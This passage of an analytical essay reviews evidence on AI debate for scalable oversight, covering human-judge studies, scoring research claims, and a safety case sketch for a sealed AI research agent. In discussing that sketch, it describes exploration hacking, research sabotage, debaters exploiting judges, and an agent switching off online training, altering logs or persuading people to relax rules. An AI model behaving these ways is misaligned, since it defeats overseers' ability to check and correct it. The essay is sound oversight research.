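Debate scored ten points higher than consultancy, partly because judges gave up a correct answer about half the time when a consultant argued against it. Debate scored seven points higher than the judges' own first answers. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

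The judges' confidence also poorly predicted whether they were right. Their average penalty under the squared-difference scoring rule was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

The public disagrees about these claims, but experts could settle them by reading published studies, which the debaters could also cite. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no special access to the answers. They generated 200 debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 questions about little-known developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote one true and one false statement for each question.

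In this experiment, debate raised people's accuracy by about 16 points, but consultancy didn't help. Accuracy was 51.3% before consultancy and 48.8% after. Judges' confidence was somewhat more useful here. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Even when debate raises average accuracy, judges may be responding partly to style, as they did with Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

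There may also be better ways to use two AI advisers than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers worked together to resolve their disagreements while a weaker AI judge followed the discussion. The judge was more accurate than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. This fits Lechner and colleagues' examples in which cooperating debaters learn faster than opposed ones, although those examples are about training and this experiment did not train the models.

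### Research proposals and forecasts

For a research proposal, the closest thing to a right answer is usually expert opinion, and experts often disagree. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Two experts who scored 50 proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026) had a correlation of 0.56. The experts in *InsightPro* agreed least about soundness, which is probably what someone judging an alignment agenda most needs to know.

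AI judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with each other 58% of the time and with an AI judge 68% of the time.

That may only mean that the AI judge was good at predicting the average opinion, not that it knew better than the experts. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular report 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time, but a judge who always picks the more popular report will agree with each expert 70% of the time.

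A larger study, *Ideation Arena* (2026), collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' overall preferences 60% to 73% of the time, and agreed with them least on whether a proposal was feasible.

In all these ratings, people and AI models scored the proposals without hearing a debate about them. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) does use debate, but to generate research ideas, which AI judges and two researchers then compare. Their comparison can show whether debate produces ideas that people like, but not whether it would help a judge reject a bad one.

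Forecasts are easier to score because their outcomes eventually become known. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores AI models with the same rule on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It also compares the models with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of such questions that resolve "yes". Researchers could test debate on the same questions by asking judges for a probability before and after each debate and checking whether the average penalty falls. No published experiment seems to have done this.

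### Questions with no agreed answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. The pool they drew from also included questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four AI models debated each other 1,740 times in each of two formats, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Because the questions had no right answers, the researchers could measure who won but not whether the judge was accurate.

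Researchers first asked each model for its own view several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. Models won more often when they defended the view they held. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a model can sincerely hold a false view, and it would have the same advantage when defending it.

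The judge picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. It may have recognised the better case each time or stuck to its own opinion, and without a right answer, the experiment can't show which. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also tended to favour the second speaker.

### Do these results carry over to strategic claims?

In a debate about whether an alignment agenda will scale, researchers could measure who won, how much the judge's view changed and how confident the judge became, but they cannot yet measure whether the judge moved towards the truth. Any evidence about whether such debates lead judges towards the truth has to come from questions with known answers.

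This evidence plausibly carries over to questions without checkable answers. The people judging claims about COVID-19 didn't know the answers, so a debate about an open question would have looked much the same to them. They still had to decide which objections mattered and whether to give up a belief. If debate helps people do this on many kinds of question, it probably also helps when nobody knows the answer.

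One objection to these experiments is that researchers have mostly chosen questions on which the honest debater has good evidence to show. When debaters could show verified quotations from a story hidden from the judges, people judging the debates were 28 points more accurate than people who had no help. When debaters cited sources about COVID-19, judges were seven points more accurate than in their first answers. The studies differ in too many ways to treat this as a trend, but Khan and colleagues' test without quotations also suggests that debate helps less when the evidence is weaker. Debaters arguing over a claim about future models may have nothing decisive to quote.

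The debaters may not know the answer either. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI system may be much better than people at physics and still have little idea which alignment agenda will scale.

Another problem is that most of these experiments used debaters that weren't trained to win. Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 experiments that did train them. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training with AI feedback. In mathematics, researchers can catch debaters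 exploiting a judge by checking the verdicts against the answers. If debaters exploited the judge in debates about alignment agendas, where there are no answers to check against, researchers might see only that the judge had become more confident.

So the positive results are weak evidence that debate would help with strategic claims. A failure would be stronger evidence against it, because a method that can't help judges when the truth is easy to support is unlikely to help when it is hard to support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) appropriately limits its question to "verifiable domains".

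### Two tests closer to alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues want to test oversight methods on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning those that people systematically misjudge. Because researchers can't score these tasks directly, the group proposes two kinds of substitute tasks with known answers.

The first is a task that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. For example, researchers could ask whether an experiment on a model with a planted flaw tells us much about flaws that arise in ordinary training. Specialists would give the reference answer. Non-experts would judge the same question alone, with one AI adviser, or after a debate, and the researchers would compare how close each group came to the specialists' answer.

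The COVID-19 experiment already has roughly the same form as the proposed test, with experts' fact-checks as the reference and ordinary people as judges, and so does the 2026 experiment on scientific developments. But both used factual questions, while the proposed test is about judgement.

The main difficulty is finding suitable questions. If specialists agree about the answer, the question may not be very fuzzy, and if they disagree, their answer is a poor reference. Averaging more specialists' scores reduces the effect of random disagreement but doesn't remove a bias they share. By a standard formula, if two specialists' scores correlate at 0.57, the average scores of two separate panels of seven would correlate at about 0.9.

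Random errors in the reference answers make debate look less useful than it is. Suppose debate raises non-experts' true accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 60% to 80%, and the specialists' reference answers are wrong 15% of the time, independently of the non-experts' errors. Measured accuracy would rise only from 57% to 71%. Shared errors are worse, because if non-experts adopted the specialists' mistakes after a debate, the debate would count as a success.

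The second substitute is research finished after the AI's training data ends. The debaters would get the project's records up to some date, including code, draft documents and meeting notes. Alice might argue that the method will still work in the next, larger model, and Bob that it won't. The judge would decide, and the researchers would compare the verdict with what the project found. This is closer to the scaling claim, because the judge has to predict a result from incomplete evidence and nobody in the debate can look it up.

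The debaters mustn't already know the result. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that neither a model's advertised cutoff date nor a date filter on its searches guarantees this. An audit in that study flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained after filtering. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs in some of their experiments, because more research has finished since those cutoffs. Doing this for debate would also make the debaters weaker.

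Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so a judge who always sided with Alice might score well on a test that used only published projects. Including abandoned projects would reduce this problem, but labs would have to share their records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, researchers would also need about 350 independent judgements with debate and another 350 without it. They could collect that many by asking many people about a few projects, but the result might then depend on peculiarities of those projects.

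Both designs could also test newer forms of debate. *Cognitive Science*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes testing prover-estimator debate with human participants and trying to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, which more recent debates between people haven't used.

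## Which uses of debate on research claims survive?

A lab that wanted to rely on debate would need many assumptions to hold at once. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute identified these assumptions in a 2025 safety case sketch. The sketch is an argument that a future developer might make, and they don't think anyone could make it convincingly with current techniques. It concludes that debate training would keep an AI system honest even after the system became somewhat better than people at research, which is in effect a claim that an alignment agenda will scale. So we can ask which parts of the argument a judge could assess.

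### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it questions that would take a person about 5 to 15 days to answer. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system gives them advice but can't run code. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions about values, assume that the system isn't *extremely* superhuman, and count it as honest if its answers are correct. They mainly want to rule out research sabotage, such as faked data or a paper with false results.

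They make four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays mostly honest while the company uses it.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

For the first claim, "good" means that the debaters are close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently. Developers can see whether scores have levelled off, but a debater might also stop improving because of *exploration hacking*, where it deliberately avoids certain moves so that training never rewards them. For example, Bob might never raise a strong objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that this could happen in sufficiently capable models.

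Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. They don't know how to get such a guarantee, but one of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

A commenter on UK AISI's blog version objected that this requirement contains most of the alignment problem. If the system knows a password that the judge could check instantly, but the debaters never mention it, trial and error won't find it. A complete guarantee would have to make the system reveal everything it knows that people could verify, which the commenter thought was about as hard as aligning it. The commenter also thought developers could handle some cases at some levels of capability. That may be enough for the system in the sketch, but it wouldn't support the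 claim that debate scales without limit.

The second claim needs arguments that are stable and not obfuscated, and judges with small systematic errors. The developers would use a model to simulate human judges, which is a concern because Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. A debater could also define a term differently in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination penalises this, but there is no such penalty in prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind.

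The third claim depends on *online training*. While the agent is in use, the developers run debates about its answers and actions and regularly retrain it, so its incentives stay the same even if its tasks change.

The fourth claim depends on *low stakes*, meaning that a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, then compare how many bad actions sabotage would need with how many the error rate allows. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. An average run has ten. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But the average would be the same if one run in a hundred had 1,000 bad actions, easily enough for sabotage, and the others had none. Developers therefore need to limit the errors in each run as well as the average.

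### What could a judge assess?

| Claim | Part | The judge's position | Worth of a debate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good at the game | Efficient debaters close to equilibrium exist | Can check a proof | High, for the kind of debaters in the proof |
| | Training scores have levelled off | Can check the logs | High, but it doesn't explain why they levelled off |
| | Neither debater is holding back | Lacks the facts | A better move would refute it; finding none shows little |
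| 2. Good means honest | Debate gives nearly the same answers as working through every argument | Can check a proof; must judge whether real arguments are stable | High for the proof, modest for stability |
| | Working through every argument would lead to the truth | Must judge | An informed opinion |
| | Human judges' systematic errors are small | Can check on questions with known answers; lacks the facts on others | High on known answers, low elsewhere |
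| 3. Honesty lasts | Online training is running as planned | Can check code and logs | High |
| | Retraining will keep up with new tasks | Lacks the facts | A forecast |
| 4. Errors are tolerable | The error rate allows too few bad actions for sabotage | Can check the arithmetic | High, if the inputs are right |
| | Sabotage needs at least that many actions | Must judge | A shorter plan would refute it; finding none is weak support |
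| | The set-up will stay in place | Can check past runs; lacks the facts about later ones | High for the past, low for the future |

The judge can check only some parts of each of the four claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, leaving blank the evidence for stability and the evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training can go wrong, which they call "mostly a hunch". The case also requires all four claims to be true. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

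Using debate to assess this case could be circular. When the debaters come from the same training, a verdict on whether they are holding back is reliable only if they are not holding back. Developers could use an older model that they trust for other reasons, but it might know too little to notice the problem.

### Finding a counterexample

Bob can refute a claim about *every* model up to level C by producing just one that misbehaves too often, and the judge can have someone test that model. In the comments on UK AISI's post, a member of its team defended debate on similar grounds, arguing that people can often evaluate a flaw they would never have found themselves.

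To certify the claim, the judge would have to know that no such model exists. Bob's failure to find one is evidence only to the extent that he would have found it if it existed. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before the debate, and Bob never raises a false alarm. If he finds 80% of real flaws, his failure to find one raises the probability of the claim to 83%, but if he finds only 20% of them, it rises to just 56%. Developers could estimate his success rate by planting flaws in research they trust, but flaws that nobody thinks of planting may be harder to find.

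This limit applies beyond debate. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, argues that testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) are crucial for finding failures but can't rule out important classes of problems. It wants researchers to build systems whose safety properties they can analyse before deployment.

When Alice makes a claim about future models, Bob can't produce one as a counterexample, so he usually has to attack her argument instead. He might show that the model in her main experiment could recognise the test. Her conclusion may still be true, but she has lost a reason for believing it, which is useful to know for a lab that was about to rely on that experiment.

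Debate fails at this task if Bob can't find the flaw, doesn't reveal it, or persuades the judge of a flaw that isn't real. The judge can guard against false alarms by testing the counterexample, when this can be done safely.

### When the right answer is "not shown"

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed telling the judge to reward debaters who admit ignorance, provided they successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, debaters could avoid every difficult question.

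They illustrate the rule with a board game. Alice and Bob have 100 moves to settle who would win with perfect play. Alice says the game will last too long for that. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong. If he doesn't, she has shown that the answer depends on longer play. It isn't enough for her to say that very long games are possible. In Go, for example, people have constructed artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games very rarely last more than 400.

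Alice could make a similar claim about an alignment agenda: no experiment the lab can run today would distinguish an agenda that scales from one that fails above level C. Bob can refute this by describing such an experiment. Deciding whether his experiment would tell the two apart still takes some judgement, but it is much easier than deciding whether the agenda will scale.

"Not shown" is also the right verdict when an argument is too sensitive to small errors, since a true claim can have such an argument. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate returns no answer for unstable questions, so instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe. In the newer protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice loses immediately if her argument is too sensitive, and a lab would have to record that loss as "not shown".

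A judge who keeps changing sides is another sign that a question is unsettled. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, the debate isn't working. A stable opinion near the end doesn't prove the verdict right, but a lab can measure stability without knowing the answer.

In the comments on UK AISI's post, a member of the team compared this kind of restraint to the history of physics. People noticed the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Debaters might likewise show that a question lies outside the range where people have tested their theories, even if they can't convince the judge of a better one. The team member was answering a commenter's objection that some formal theories in philosophy clearly fail on certain questions, but nobody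 can say exactly where they are reliable. Alignment researchers may have the same difficulty, because they don't know at what level of capability today's results stop applying.

A verdict of "not shown" is useful only if the lab has decided beforehand to wait, or choose a safer plan, when neither side has made its case. A lab that requires proof that the agenda *won't* scale before it stops will usually go ahead, because Bob can rarely prove that either.

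### Proofs, code and logs

Debate is a good way to check crisp parts of a research claim that are too long for a person to read. In the sketch, for example, developers have to show that online training took place as planned. Bob could point to the log entry where an update failed, and the judge would need to read only that entry and perhaps a few around it. He could do the same for a mistake in the code that counts bad actions.

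A computer can check a Lean proof without a debate, so debaters are more useful for asking whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. They are also useful for checking code and logs, where somebody has to know what to look for.

This use fails if the log is incomplete or false. Buhl and colleagues note that developers may need evidence that the agent won't tamper with the set-up, for example by switching off online training. An agent that can do that might also be able to alter the log, so the log should be stored where the agent can't change it. Even a complete and accurate log wouldn't settle the fuzzy parts of the case.

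### Rewarding answers that survive debate

Developers could also use verdicts to train an AI research agent, as in the sketch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds a benefit from this kind of reward. In its experiment, a weaker judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and in debate also sees a critic's position or argument. The judge's decision then serves as the reward. The questions had answers that researchers could check.

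For research claims, the reward would sometimes be wrong. That can be acceptable if the errors are rare and fairly random and do little harm. If they are systematic, the agent will learn to exploit them, and online training against the same judge will keep rewarding it for doing so.

Geoffrey Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A debater trained against a fixed judge could similarly become good at persuading that judge and worse at research.

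Developers may want more than honest answers. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information it shouldn't through the transcript. A reward for correct answers doesn't discourage this.

### How expensive is one wrong verdict?

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of low stakes from Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, and k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything the lab could lose. For T decisions and a remaining error rate of ε′, they suggest that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, would be at most on the order of

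ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from correcting the system through training, and its average per decision shrinks as T grows. The second is the loss from errors that training doesn't remove, and it stays at ρε′ per decision.

A verdict on which experiment to run next fits this model well. If a wrong choice wastes at most two weeks of one person's work and 1% of choices stay wrong, the average loss is at most about 48 minutes of work per choice. The lab will also usually notice when an experiment leads nowhere.

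A verdict on whether to deploy a much more capable system doesn't meet this condition. One mistake could destroy everything the lab is trying to protect, so ρk is large even if the lab retrains after every decision. A good average over many decisions also doesn't help a lab that may not get to make another one. Carlsmith notes that errors in evaluating research in other fields may have lower stakes than errors in alignment.

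In practice, these two kinds of verdict are hard to separate. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems in careful, low-stakes conditions could do essential research on aligning later systems. A wrong paper does little harm while it stays inside the datacentre, but the company may later cite it as a reason to deploy a new model. The stakes of a verdict therefore depend on how people use it, and they may not know how they will use it when they ask for it.

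The sketch has a partial safeguard. Before anyone uses a paper, a separate "checker" version of the model debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Suppose a single debate passes 20% of false papers and 90% of true ones. If the debates are independent, five of them pass only about 0.03% of false papers and 59% of true ones. But a bias that makes the judge accept a false paper once will probably make the judge accept it all five times. Correlated errors across papers can mislead the company in the same way.

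One of the sketch's authors agreed in the comments that low stakes were its weakest part, and said the team should have put more emphasis on the risk that people won't keep to the set-up. The system might persuade someone to relax the rules, or interfere with its own training. Another commenter doubted that debate could settle questions such as "deploy safe AI system version N+1", even without deception, because the answer depends on how the world will react.

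Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail when the stakes are high. They suggest holding debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes one, which would lower the risk from each action. They think this might repair the third claim, but not the fourth.

### What does Irving expect from theory now?

Irving left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. It plans to work on debate alongside several other approaches, including learning theory and the study of how models acquire stable personalities, because its founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed.

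Resolution's founders want *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training method will make unsafe behavior acceptably rare if developers use enough data and training time. They hope to prove these guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They write in their launch statement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they also expect their theories to be toy models, so even a formal proof will never remove the need for more tests. They call debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. Lechner and colleagues similarly argue that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors.

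Irving was fairly pessimistic about the present state of the theory when Reed, the podcast's host, interviewed him on June 29, 2026. He said nobody could yet prove that any method of scalable oversight would work, even in a toy model of a superintelligent system that relies on rules of thumb. He also said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. In the 2025 sketch, he and his co-authors had been optimistic that prover-estimator debate would avoid that problem. He still expects scalable oversight to be part of whatever works, probably together with research on personalities and on how models learn.

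He argues for theory because no existing model is superintelligent. Labs can experiment on their best models or design small experiments that imitate a future problem. Theory is another way to study the future, by writing down a mathematical model of it. He mentioned that when today's models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, so we can learn little from experiments with them about long debates between much stronger systems.

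Many researchers at AI companies put more weight on experiments. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic praises model organisms because they give researchers "a testing ground for iteration". In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automating work against failures such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which it chose partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark considers the current situation broadly fine because the industry has learned to monitor failures and work on them, but he thinks researchers will need better techniques to be confident in systems that build their own successors.

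There is also an argument that debate's theoretical limits matter less than they seem. In a 2023 discussion under *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a member of OpenAI's alignment team said they didn't see why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds, because there had never been good reason to think debate would scale indefinitely. The team wanted to use scalable oversight to align AI systems that do research at roughly human level, which could then help with the rest of the alignment work. This is a reasonable reply if the lab can tell when debate has stopped working. The PSPACE theorem doesn't help with that, because it doesn't establish how capable a real debater can become before a real judge fails.

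Irving concedes that the labs prefer experiments because they have long seen experiments work, and that "they might be right". The history of debate gives some support to both sides. Researchers first found obfuscated arguments in experiments with people, but more experiments of that kind couldn't have established the limit that Li and colleagues proved for every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. No one has yet shown that a protocol designed by theorists works in training on open-ended research.
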